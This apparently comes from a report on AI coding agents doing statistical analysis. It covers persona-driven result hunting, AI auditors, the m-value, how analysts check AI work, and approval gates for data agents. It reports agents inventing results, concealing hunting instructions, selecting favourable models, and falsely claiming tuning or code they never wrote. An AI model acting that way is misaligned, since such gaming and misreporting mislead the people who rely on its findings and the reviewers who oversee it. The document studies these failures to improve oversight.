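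Those results matter because of what a p-value means. It is the probability of a result at least this strong when no real effect exists, and the calculation assumes that the analyst would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, work through a mild violation. An agent can report analysis A or analysis B, and it reports A with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is A's p-value. It therefore leans towards A when A looks strong, but doesn't always pick it. If there is no real effect, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports A half the time. The chance that such a report has a p-value of $u$ or less is

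$$\frac{\int_0^u (1-t)\,dt}{1/2} = 2u - u^2.$$

For $u = 0.05$ this comes to 0.0975, so the agent's mild preference between two options is enough to nearly double the test's false alarm rate from the intended 5%.

AI agents can run many tests in search of a significant result. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. The agents sometimes adjusted for the number of tests they had run, but the adjustment was inadequate because they had decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

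A report may also omit choices made in the one analysis it describes. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared code with write-ups for 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of the soccer data. About 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code were missing from the write-ups.

### Nearly five thousand analyses of three questions

Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses to see how much agents' conclusions vary and what shifts them. They used the soccer records, a trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and American election surveys. With the surveys, they tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made the remaining choices itself. The four language models, two from the Claude 4.5 generation and two from Qwen3, are now fairly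 old.

Each run used one of five prompts, or personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The other two told the agent to search for the set of choices that most favoured the hypothesis, and the more forceful one also told it not to mention this purpose in its report.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited every run. It read the whole transcript, including code and intermediate outputs, scored the work on 13 criteria, and passed 3,303 runs (67%). The failures included reports with invented results and analyses that estimated the wrong quantity.

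The runs that passed still disagreed, and on the television question their estimates ranged from negative to positive. Different models given the same persona could also differ considerably in how often they supported a hypothesis, especially on the soccer and programming data. The hunting prompts had a large effect. Compared with the sceptical prompt, the more forceful hunting prompt raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 points on the programming trial. Simply describing the hypothesis as false or true made little difference.

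The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder prompts and 53% to 57% under the hunting prompts, so it evidently detected much of the hunting. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

The spread also depends on how much the request leaves open. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them depart from it, the agents' results clustered around that team's original estimate.

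### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether agents drift towards a conclusion when a prompt gives them a belief but doesn't ask them to support it. They chose four disputed questions about the effects of immigration on support for welfare, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria on body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas. On immigration, one wanted much tougher laws and the other much looser ones. They also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously.

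The agents ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then chose one of the 100 models as its main finding. With 20 agents for each persona, the experiment produced 160 reports. An AI reviewer failed 23 of them, and the comparisons below exclude those.

On immigration, the two groups tended to report effects in opposite directions. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the pro-immigration agents' average estimate of the change in support for welfare was 0.020, or two percentage points, higher than the other group's. The gap among 42 human teams was 0.028, so the agents reproduced about 72% of it. Opposing personas also diverged on the other three questions. On immigration, they still differed by 0.008 after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures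 among countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

The human figure is an unreliable benchmark, though. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reanalysed Borjas and Breznau's data and found a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideological pattern. When they corrected the error, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. This undermines the 72% figure but not the gap between the agents, which comes from a controlled experiment.

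### What the reviewers approved

The AI reviewer, GPT-5.4 running in Codex, passed 137 of the 160 reports. Miao and colleagues also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics judge each of 40 analyses, and 31 were passed by a majority of their three judges. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ detectably between opposing personas. Someone who commissioned a report from each of two opposing personas could therefore have received two approved reports with contradictory answers.

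The experts agreed only weakly with one another. Pairs of experts averaged 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The AI reviewer matched the majority of experts on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), for an AC1 of 0.52, which Miao and colleagues call moderate. If the AI passed 86% of those 40 analyses, as it did overall, two reviewers passing analyses at random at these rates would also agree about 70% of the time.

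Both kinds of reviewer worked from a structured summary of the chosen analysis, which listed its outcome, sample, controls and model, and had to decide whether a competent researcher could defend that analysis. The summary did not show the other 99 models. The auditor in Bertran and colleagues' experiment could read the whole transcript, and it rejected far more runs where the agent had hunted for a result. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the hunting prompts were much cruder than a stated belief, but they suggest that a reviewer needs the transcript to judge how an analysis was selected.

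Gao and Xiao also had AI reviewers comment on their 150 agents' reports and let the agents revise. The spread of estimates barely changed, although 42% of agents switched to a different measure. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. The spread among agents using the same kind of measure mostly collapsed, but apparently because they were copying. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

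### Exploration and selection

Because Miao and colleagues logged all 100 models from each agent, they could see where the bias entered. Let $G_r$ be the gap between opposing personas' average estimates in round $r$, and $G_{\text{final}}$ the gap between the findings they reported. Then

$$G_{\text{final}} = G_1 + (G_{10} - G_1) + (G_{\text{final}} - G_{10}).$$

The gap was close to zero in round 1, then grew substantially at two stages on all four questions. Between round 1 and round 10 it grew through exploration, as the agents tried different kinds of analysis. Between round 10 and the reported finding it grew through selection, as each agent picked a favourable result from those it already had.

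According to their notes, two agents with opposing personas ran a simple regression and found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and planned to adjust for them. Either response would be defensible, but an agent may look for distortion only when the result conflicts with its persona.

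Exploration is also harder to catch. A log of 100 models would show if an agent had picked an unusually favourable one. But if the agent has spent nine rounds moving towards the measures that suit it, its final choice may look quite typical of its own log. (Whether to keep such logs is a matter for record-keeping.)

### A study in which beliefs changed little

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) reports a different result from a similar experiment on the immigration question. The researchers told some agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and compared them with agents that received no such statement. Each condition had 20 runs of Claude Code and 20 of Codex.

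The belief seemed to change the agents' methods. Claude Code tended to include more countries and simplify its models, while Codex more often adjusted for fixed differences between countries and years, though no single change was large enough to rule out chance. The average estimate hardly moved, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Claude Code concluded that immigration reduces support in 2 of 20 runs without the belief and 5 of 20 with it. Codex reached that conclusion in 3 runs without the belief and 4 with it. Chance could easily account for either difference.

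| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pro-immigration against anti-immigration | Anti-immigration against no stated belief |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, with a repeat on GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Statement of belief | In the system prompt, with a reminder every round | In the opening of the prompt |
| Search | 100 models in ten rounds | A written plan, then as many models as the agent chose |
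| Estimate compared | The one model each agent selected | The average of all models in each run |

The studies probably disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Opposing personas push agents' results in opposite directions, so those results should differ more from each other than from a neutral agent's. Averaging all the models in a run also hides the effect of selecting one at the end.

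Averaging would not hide exploration, so the absence of a shift there needs another explanation. Miao and colleagues' agents had to keep searching, with a reminder of their perspective before each round. Their persona also included an instruction to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a plan first and were not forced through a sequence of rounds, so they may have had less opportunity to drift. Newer models may also be harder to steer, and Gunsilius and colleagues report signs that personas have less effect on the latest generation. Neither study tested the reminders or the forced rounds separately, so these explanations are guesses.

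Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a blunter prompt, which told agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping margins of error, while its verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. Codex's rose from 3 to 5. In 12 of the 20 Claude Code runs with this prompt, the plan gave no rule for deciding whether the hypothesis had support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. Without the prompt, 9 plans lacked a rule, and only 2 of those runs ended in support. A reviewer who checked only the regressions would have found little wrong. Asking the agent at the start what result would fail to support the hypothesis takes one sentence and makes it much easier to spot a verdict that doesn't follow from the estimates.

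### The m-value

If a question has thousands of defensible analyses, a reviewer might want to know where the reported one falls among them. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, short for multiverse value. It compares the reported result with those of other analyses that someone might have run on the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with results that the same analysis might have produced on other data.

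Let $t_0$ be the reported result, $A$ a complete set of analytic choices, $T(D_{\text{obs}}, A)$ the result of applying those choices to the observed data, and $\Pi$ the distribution of acceptable analyses. The m-value is

$$m(t_0;\Pi) = 2\min\Big\{\Pr_{A\sim\Pi}[T(D_{\text{obs}},A)\le t_0],\ \Pr_{A\sim\Pi}[T(D_{\text{obs}},A)\ge t_0]\Big\}.$$

Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues sample them with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They run agents with opposing and neutral personas, log every model the agents fit, and discard those that fail an AI review. If $K$ results $T_1, \ldots, T_K$ remain, the estimate is

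$$\widehat{m} = 2\min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k \mathbf{1}[T_k\le t_0],\ \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbf{1}[T_k\ge t_0]\Big\}.$$

Suppose an agent tells the bakery's owner that a loyalty card increased spending, with a test statistic of 2.6. She has other agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of the same data. The statistic is 2.6 or higher in 6 of them and lower in the other 194, so the reported result is more favourable than nearly all the alternatives. The m-value is twice the smaller share, or 2 × 6/200 = 0.06. If the 200 analyses were independent, its standard error would be $2\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97/200}$, or about 0.024. But analyses by the same agent tend to be similar, so Miao and colleagues calculate uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

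Now suppose she adds 100 analyses by agents with a persona that believes in loyalty cards, and 24 of these reach 2.6. That makes 30 out of 300, and the m-value rises to 0.20, although the data and the report are unchanged. Gunsilius and colleagues make this objection, and Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared set of analyses.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100. The middle 95% of test statistics ranged from −5.3, a strongly significant negative effect, to 2.9, a significant positive one. They then compared 897 human analyses with this distribution. If the human analyses were random draws from the same set, 5% would have m-values below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results and 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

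Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting. It may be, but the human teams may also have used methods that the agents never tried. About a fifth of the human analyses belonged to families of models that the agents did not produce. Gao and Xiao saw a starker case in their trading data, where all 150 agents fitted a trend line and none used a relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions. (The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the trend line.)

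### Which analyses get sampled

In their experiment, Miao and colleagues prompted agents to vary seven things: the outcome, the measure of exposure, the statistical method, the sample, the time period, the construction of variables and the controls. A fixed list makes analyses easier to compare, but agents may never vary a choice that isn't on it, and the m-value will then understate how much the answer could change.

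Balaji and colleagues found that a list can miss many choices. Of the 1,120 choices they extracted, 33% fitted none of the 21 categories into which Bertran and colleagues had sorted the choices in 207 soccer analyses. ForkSCOPE builds its categories from the code, and a person settles doubtful cases. It found 17 choices that arose in at least a quarter of the analyses and on which those analyses were genuinely divided. One was how to handle players with no skin-tone rating, and this choice helped to predict the verdict. Missing data does not have a heading of its own among the seven headings.

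The AI reviewer also shapes the sample, because it decides which analyses count as acceptable. If it misses a mistake that the agents commonly make, a correct analysis will look extreme. In the child-welfare example, six older models never wrote suitable code, so an analyst who did the job properly might well have received a very low m-value. An unusual result is worth checking, but being unusual is not evidence that it is wrong.

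Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that needs no list of alternative analyses. They rerun the agent with the same prompt on random subsets of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. The corrected p-value is $p \times \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the agent's chance of choosing that analysis when the analysis gives a p-value of $p$ or lower, divided by its overall chance of choosing it. If the reported p-value is 0.03 and the agent is twice as likely as usual to choose the analysis on such favourable data, the corrected value is 0.06. In simulations, this reduced the false alarm rate to nearly 5%. But the method assumes that the prompt doesn't depend on the data. That assumption fails when an analyst looks at a chart and types "try it without the outliers", which is a normal way to use a chat interface.

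Someone who has to approve a report may benefit more from knowing which choice the conclusion depends on. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices for a published study, a second rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen a result, and a third writes a script that runs the main combinations of the remaining choices. They applied it to ten studies at a median cost of $56 per study. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. A reviewer can then ask someone who knows the subject which definition makes sense.

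## How analysts check an analysis they did not write

Suppose an agent tells a bakery owner that her shop sold 1,240 croissants in May. She can read the agent's explanation and code to see what it counted. She can also ask whether her shop really sells 40 croissants a day, which is what the total works out to. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) distinguish procedure-oriented checking, where people ask what the AI did, from data-oriented checking, where they ask whether the data makes sense.

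### Twenty-two analysts and an unsure intern

Gu and colleagues watched 22 analysts at a large software company check an AI's work. In the scenario, an intern had used an AI assistant to answer a question about a dataset but wasn't sure the answer was right, and the analysts had to decide whether it was.

The answers came from the 2023 version of ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, and eight of the ten were wrong. The researchers collected real mistakes by running difficult questions through the tool, then chose a varied set, so the share of wrong answers doesn't measure how often the tool erred in normal use.

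The analysts used a prototype the researchers had built to observe behaviour. The left side showed the question, the AI's plain-language explanation and the code, which analysts could unfold. The right side showed the original table, the table after each intermediate step and the result. Analysts could sort and filter each table and see a chart of the values in each column, but they couldn't ask the AI further questions. The researchers included an error in the practice task so that analysts would be alert to mistakes. These were good conditions for checking, much better than those in a chat window that hides its code.

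The 22 analysts carried out 52 checks in total and started 41 of them with the procedure. They tended to turn to the data when something looked wrong. Analysts noticed a possible problem and kept investigating on 31 occasions, and their next step was data-oriented on 17 of them. One task asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, and the AI had missed products listed under a separate brand, Nivea Men. An analyst who suspected this confirmed it by filtering the original table by brand and looking up individual products.

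Analysts' backgrounds influenced where they looked. Some who were used to working with large datasets went straight to the tables, while a software engineer said, "as a developer, just let me look at the code". Analysts who didn't know Python could often still follow the procedure. One worked out how to answer the question in SQL and compared those steps with the AI's explanation and code comments. But several said that not fully understanding the code made them less confident in their verdicts.

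### What they caught and what they missed

General knowledge exposed some of the faults. One analyst thought 2,800 flights into a city in a day was a lot, and investigated. Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list that was meant to contain Bollywood films. Analysts also tended to notice errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it was assuming a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. It didn't, and two analysts spotted the mistake in the explanation. (How interfaces can bring assumptions to the surface is a later subject.)

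Gu and colleagues describe two analysts who accepted a wrong answer. One was a program manager who used spreadsheets every day. The task was to find how many items customers had bought in November and later returned. The AI added up the units returned when it should have counted distinct products. The manager went through the original data by hand, but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. This matched the AI's answer, so the manager approved it.

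The other was a software engineer with 15 years' experience, who was checking a count of incoming flights. The AI had applied its filters in the wrong order and counted bookings as flights. The engineer was sceptical at first, then compared the result with the explanation, the code and the data, and decided that it "looked more or less correct". The other four analysts given this task all noticed a possible problem.

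Both analysts made the mistake of judging the AI's result by its own explanation of how it got there, though neither was careless and one could read the code easily. If the AI misreads a question, its explanation, code and result may all follow from that misreading and agree with one another. Comparing them can show that the AI failed to do what it described. To check whether it did what the question required, the analyst needs an independent expectation, such as one based on a hand count or knowledge of the business.

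The AI's explanation can also be false. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of guided data analysis, records agents that claimed to have tuned a setting they had chosen at random, and in worse cases to have written code that didn't exist. Newer models may do this less, but a reader who never opens the code can't tell whether the explanation is true.

Gu and colleagues don't report how many faults the analysts found overall, but their log of the sessions gives a rough idea. Analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks on wrong answers, and in 6 of the 13 checks on right ones. The log doesn't record whether the final verdict was correct. In some of the 28, analysts may have worried about the wrong thing, and in some of the other 11, they may have recognised the error only when they reached their verdict. Even so, in more than a quarter of the checks on wrong answers, the log records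 no suspicion before the verdict, although the analysts were alert and had good tools and no deadline beyond the hour-long session.

### Judging suggestions in the middle of the work

Analysts may also have to check advice that an assistant offers while they work, as well as its finished answers. Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) studied this in *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, using a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which participants believe they are using software but a hidden person controls it. Thirteen people with strong programming and statistics skills analysed the soccer red-card data in JupyterLab, a version of the Jupyter notebook. In another room, a researcher watched their screens and sent suggestions to a side panel, drawing on ChatGPT and 32 prepared suggestions.

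Each analyst saw about 12 suggestions. Most were about planning (what to analyse and how), such as taking the players' age into account. The rest helped with execution (the code for something the analyst had already decided to do). All 13 analysts appreciated the help with execution. Twelve said that planning suggestions had raised ideas they hadn't considered, and one of them hadn't realised that the data contained skin-tone ratings from two raters. The analysts used 47 of the 91 planning suggestions that they could have built into their notebooks.

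Many of the other suggestions were unhelpful because they came at the wrong time. Nine analysts said that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at a different moment. One stopped reading a suggestion halfway through because they wanted to finish what they had started. Analysts responded better to suggestions close to their current task. For example, one who was already fitting statistical models happily accepted an offer to calculate age from the birthday column.

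Analysts often judged a suggestion by whether it matched their own plan. One was reassured when the assistant reached the conclusion they had just typed. Another, in the study of finished answers, felt more confident because the AI took the same steps they would have taken. This comparison is a quick way to spot an odd step, but it can't reveal a mistake the analyst would have made too.

It also doesn't help with unfamiliar methods. Three analysts ignored suggestions they didn't understand, and two spent time on them and remained confused. One of those two found the argument for another suggestion "very convincing" but admitted to lacking the statistical knowledge to tell whether it was right. The same person said the assistant had turned them into "this clicking machine". (The psychology behind this comes later.)

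The study recorded what analysts liked and used, but did not measure whether the 47 suggestions improved their analyses.

### Hidden assumptions and 24 seconds of checking

Professional data scientists spent very little time checking AI-generated code when checking was not their main task. In *Challenges in Using Conversational AI for Data Science*, Chopra, Singha and colleagues (2025) watched 14 of them use ChatGPT on records of emergency medical calls in New York. The participants had four tasks, including splitting a column in three and choosing which variables to use in a prediction. On average, they spent 302 seconds writing prompts, 57 adapting the code and 24 validating it, apparently over the whole session. The percentages in the paper don't quite match these averages, but validation still has the smallest share. The participants didn't have to finish the tasks, and nothing depended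 on their answers, so they may check more carefully at work.

All 14 participants had to deal with unstated assumptions that ChatGPT had made. It often guessed what kind of data a column contained from the column's name alone, which led to failed models and meaningless charts. One column listed a borough, an area code and a postal code, separated by semicolons, but some rows had no postal code. Participants typically hadn't noticed this and so didn't mention it, and ChatGPT wrote code that assumed every row had all three parts. The code crashed, which at least showed participants that the column was inconsistent. A modern agent would probably repair the code and carry on, and the analyst might never learn of the problem.

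ChatGPT also kept including a line that loaded the data from the file, even late in a conversation. Some participants ran it by accident, which overwrote the table they had been working on and forced them to rerun the notebook from the top. They realised what had happened, but someone who didn't would have gone on to analyse the raw data, believing it was clean.

Chopra and colleagues then surveyed other data scientists, 98 of whom had used language models in their work. Asked whether ChatGPT's code was easy to verify, 48% agreed and 44% disagreed. One of the 14 observed participants called ChatGPT's confident tone "extremely deceiving" because it had no information about their data.

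### Spreadsheet users and long answers

People with little programming experience have fewer ways to check an analysis. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, worked with 15 spreadsheet users, seven of whom had never programmed. Each brought their own problem, such as sorting people into age groups or choosing an apartment. A researcher turned their requests into prompts for Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and discussed each reply with them. This method, which the researchers call participatory prompting, removes some of the difficulty of writing prompts, so the remaining problems were mostly about understanding and using the answers.

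Several participants found the answers too long or too technical. One had to ask repeatedly before Bing Chat reduced a 15-line function to three lines. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's wordier "creative" mode to give participants more to react to, which must account for some of the length. But length matters for oversight because longer answers give analysts more to check.

Some participants tested a suggested formula on their own data, or ran code on test data before using it on real data. Others followed the links Bing Chat gave as sources, and one of them remarked that "it might have just been quicker to find the sources yourself". Another tried to verify everything but said this wasn't always feasible.

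How much analysts checked depended partly on the stakes. One analyst trusted a reply because the question was unimportant, and another accepted anything that "sounded right" unless they really needed it to be correct. This is a sensible way to ration effort if people know the stakes when they ask, but the stakes can change later, as when a rough sales figure requested out of curiosity ends up in a loan application.

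### Reports from 2025 and 2026

All four of these studies used systems from around 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes, and current agents do far more work between human checks. The studies' error rates are therefore out of date, but people's checking habits may have changed less.

The more recent interviews suggest that many people check mainly by looking at the results. Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, interviewed 18 people who make data visualisations, in September and October 2025. They use the title phrase for analysis in which a person mostly describes what they want and a language model does the work. The interviewees mentioned these checks, among others:

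| Check | People who mentioned it, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot-checking a few data points | 5 |
| Checking descriptive statistics, such as the minimum and maximum | 5 |
| Running the code | 4 |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same or another model to check or run tests | 3 |
| Reading through the code | 2 |

Only two of Spivak and colleagues' interviewees mentioned reading the code, whereas most checks by the 22 analysts began with the AI's procedure. The difference doesn't prove that habits have changed, because the 22 analysts were told to judge an answer and an explanation in front of them, while the interviewees were describing their everyday work from memory. The interviews are probably closer to what analysts do when nobody is watching.

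Analysts can catch obvious errors by looking at the output, but this check can miss errors that produce plausible results. One interviewee got a map with obvious errors after asking a model to shade certain states. The model missed one state and, when asked to add it, also shaded the whole Eastern seaboard. On the next attempt, it coloured in the Canadian provinces. Another interviewee said the most common problem was code that ran but grouped the data incorrectly, with results that "usually look very fine at first glance".

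Software developers rely on similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, describes their methods of reviewing an agent's finished work as imperfect but necessary for doing a good enough job. Developers can at least run automated tests, but *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) reports that even the deliberate checks data analysts make differ from formal code testing.

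In *MUSE* (2026), participants using a recent data science agent completed 50% of their tasks successfully when the system gave no warnings of possible mistakes, and 90% when it did. The agents' most frequent mistake was making unverified assumptions about the structure or meaning of the data (56%), followed by failing to inspect missing values (16%). Yet warnings about how the agent had interpreted the data or the subject attracted less attention than others. Users revised the work in response to two of them and asked about one. These warnings are harder to act on because the user has to know what a column means and can't resolve them just by clicking a button.

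### Checking a figure for monthly returns

The bakery also sells biscuit tins by post. On 5 December the owner asks an agent what share of November's orders customers have sent back, and it answers 10.8%. The agent joined a table with a row for each order to a table with a row for each returned tin, matching them by order number and keeping the orders without returns. It then divided the number of rows that had a return by the total number of rows.

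Five checks take her a long way from that answer:

| Check | What she finds | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the notebook on a fresh kernel | November had 1,000 orders, not 800. A filter from an earlier question had removed the wholesale orders, and its cell is no longer on the page. | 8.7% |
| Count the rows before and after the join | The 1,000 orders became 1,030 rows, because some customers returned several tins. | 6.0% |
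| Work through some cases by hand | Order numbers restart every January, so the join matched 10 of the orders to last year's returns. | 5.0% |
| Count the missing values | Twenty returned tins have no order number, so they matched nothing. | 5.0% to 7.0% |
| Ask what the measure means | Customers have 30 days to return an order, and most of November's orders are still within that period. | Not final |

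In the agent's session, 740 orders had no returns and 60 had 90 returned tins between them. The join therefore produced 740 + 90 = 830 rows, which gives 90/830, or 10.8%. The rerun restores 200 wholesale orders, none of which had returns, and gives 90/1,030, or 8.7%. Counting each order once gives 60/1,000, or 6.0%.

Analysts should first rerun the notebook in a fresh session, because the other checks are wasted if the table in memory is the wrong one. A rerun can also expose damage from code that failed halfway. *IDA-Bench* found that after such failures, agents sometimes assume that every earlier step succeeded. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code itself. In a chat window, the closest equivalent is to upload the file to a new conversation and ask again. The agent may then write different code, so a different answer could come from a new analytic choice rather than from leftover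 data.

Row counts reveal joins that multiply or lose rows, such as the merge without a key that Yan and colleagues describe. They can miss a join that does both. If a join on a table of 1,000 orders drops 30 and duplicates 30 others, the row count is still 1,000, so the analyst should also count the distinct order numbers.

Working through cases by hand means taking an order that the agent marked as returned and finding the actual return slip. For one of them, the slip is dated December of last year, eleven months before the customer placed the order. Whether she finds such a case depends on how many she tries. If $K$ of $N$ cases are wrong and she picks $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one is

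$$1 - \binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

If 10 of 60 returned orders are badly matched, an analyst who traces five at random has a 61% chance of finding at least one bad match, and tracing ten raises that to 86%. If only 1% of the rows in a large table were wrong, a random sample of five would include a wrong one about 5% of the time. She will usually do better by picking awkward cases, such as an order with several returned tins or one placed on the last day of the month.

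Because the order numbers are missing, the share could be anywhere from 5.0% to 7.0%. It stays at 5.0% if none of the 20 tins came from a November order that she hasn't already counted, and rises to 70/1,000, or 7.0%, if each came from a different uncounted November order. More code won't narrow this range, but the person who unpacks the parcels might remember where the tins came from.

An analyst checking a return rate needs to think most carefully about its definition. She asked about orders, so an order counts as fully returned even if the customer keeps three tins and sends back one. Counting tins, or counting everything returned in November regardless of when it was bought, would give a different figure. Customers also have 30 days to return an order, a limit that doesn't appear in either table. October's customers have all had their 30 days, but most of November's have not, so comparing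 the two months today would make November's return rate look too low. She can wait until the end of December, or compare both months now using only returns made within five days of the order.

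## Approvals, sandboxes and undo

The bakery owner made all five checks on her return rate after the agent had finished. Other controls limit what an agent may do, and they matter most when it can change the data as well as read it.

Suppose the agent notices that its join multiplies some orders and proposes to "remove duplicate returns" by keeping one row per order number and deleting the rest from the live table. This would delete 49 of the 110 rows behind the November figure. Thirty of those rows record additional tins from orders that already have a row. The other 19 come from the 20 rows with no order number, because a database that groups rows by order number puts all the blanks in one group, and only one row per group is kept. The reported share would fall from 8.7% to 6.0%, which is closer to the truth, but the bakery would lose its record of 49 returned tins.

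Damage to data and wrong conclusions are separate problems. The agent's original answer of 10.8% was badly wrong, but it did not damage the tables. The controls below mostly address damage to data.

### One deletion at the gate

An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. The language model can't delete anything itself. It produces a tool call, which names a tool, such as one that runs SQL, and supplies the arguments, such as a deletion statement. Normally the surrounding software carries out the call at once. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026), if the developer has marked the tool as needing approval, the software holds the call, saves the state of the run and sends the request to a person, who may answer hours later.

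Holloran advises against relying on the agent's own explanation, though it is the easiest thing to show the person approving an action. The explanation comes from the same model whose action needs checking, and "remove duplicate returns" sounds like routine cleanup. He recommends displaying the tool and its actual arguments, along with an estimate of the effect from ordinary code. In his example, the screen reads "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", which anyone could question without training. For the bakery, it might read "Delete 49 of 110 rows", and the owner could object without knowing any SQL.

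According to *Permission modes*, from the data company Snowflake, users of its agent CoCo can choose Allow once, Allow for session, Always allow or Reject. Seqera's *Command approval* describes a command-line assistant that also has an Edit option for changing a command before it runs, which is handy for fixing a small mistake such as a wrong date.

A lasting approval can cover more than the user intended. Snowflake ties approval of SQL to the statement on the screen, so a statement with a different target triggers a new prompt. *Manage approvals and permissions*, for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, describes approving a command by its opening words, which also approves any arguments that follow. This is reasonable for a narrow command, but data agents do much of their work by running Python, and a Python script can delete files, contact websites or send SQL to a database. An analyst who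 clicks "always" for Python has approved nearly everything. Gradion AI's *Approvals and permissions* describes a partial solution in which the user approves a block of code as a whole, and the software then intercepts each shell command or tool call inside it and asks again, though this means more prompts.

After approval, the software resumes from the saved state and runs the call. Holloran points out that the person who clicked may not have the right to perform the action, or may have lost it while the request was waiting, so the software should check permissions again at execution. He adds that a double click or a crash can replay an approval, so that a price increase takes effect twice. To prevent this, he suggests giving each call an identifier and refusing to run the same call twice.

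If the owner rejects the deletion, the agent receives the refusal as its next input and continues working. It may well try the same deletion in another form unless she gives a reason. A reason such as "These are separate tins" would point it towards counting distinct orders, which fixes the calculation without deleting anything.

### What runs without asking

According to Databricks' *Navigate Genie Code*, new Genie Code users now start in auto-approve mode, in which a classifier, a separate AI check, compares each proposed action with the request and approves or blocks it. Older guides may not reflect this default. A tutorial from Microsoft, which offers Databricks on its cloud, says the agent asks for approval before running code. CoCo still asks for approval by default and offers a similar automatic mode as a preview.

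| Action | Genie Code, default | CoCo, default | CoCo, Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only query | Runs | Asks | Runs |
| Editing files | Runs on the user's own files | Runs on most files, asks about sensitive ones | Runs in the workspace |
| Changing or deleting data | Runs if it fits the request and the user owns or named the table | Asks | Classifier decides whether to ask |
| Using the network | Blocks calls that send data to third parties | Follows a list of addresses | Classifier decides whether to ask |

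Databricks describes auto-approve as "a productivity feature, not a security boundary" and advises users to turn it off when working with production data, even though it is the default. The classifier checks whether an action fits the request, not whether the request was wise. It will let the agent drop a table that the user names, but should block it from dropping one that she never mentioned. It's hard to say whether it would block the deletion of the returned tins, since the owner asked about that table but never asked for a deletion.

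Other notebooks ask for approval at different points. marimo's *Agents* describes a chat panel whose agent can rewrite cells but by default leaves them marked as stale, so they don't run until the user runs them. A line in a settings file lets them run without waiting for the user. In Hex's *Notebook agent*, the user must Confirm or Undo every cell the agent touches, and the agent asks before deleting cells. Agents in Jupyter AI 3.0.0, an extension for Jupyter, ask before writing files or running commands. VS Code's Accept and Run button approves a cell's text and executes it in one click.

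With marimo pair, the notebook itself does little to restrict the agent, which can run code and install packages. Whether a person must approve these actions depends on the coding agent's settings. In Claude Code, a classifier has made most of these approval decisions by default on individual and team plans since August 2026.

A chat window with an uploaded file carries less risk of this kind. ChatGPT's Python environment can use files made available to the session, so a careless deletion removes the uploaded copy but leaves the original on the analyst's computer. However, n1n's *ChatGPT Containers Now Support Bash, Package Management, and File Downloads* reports that ChatGPT can now install packages and fetch files from the internet.

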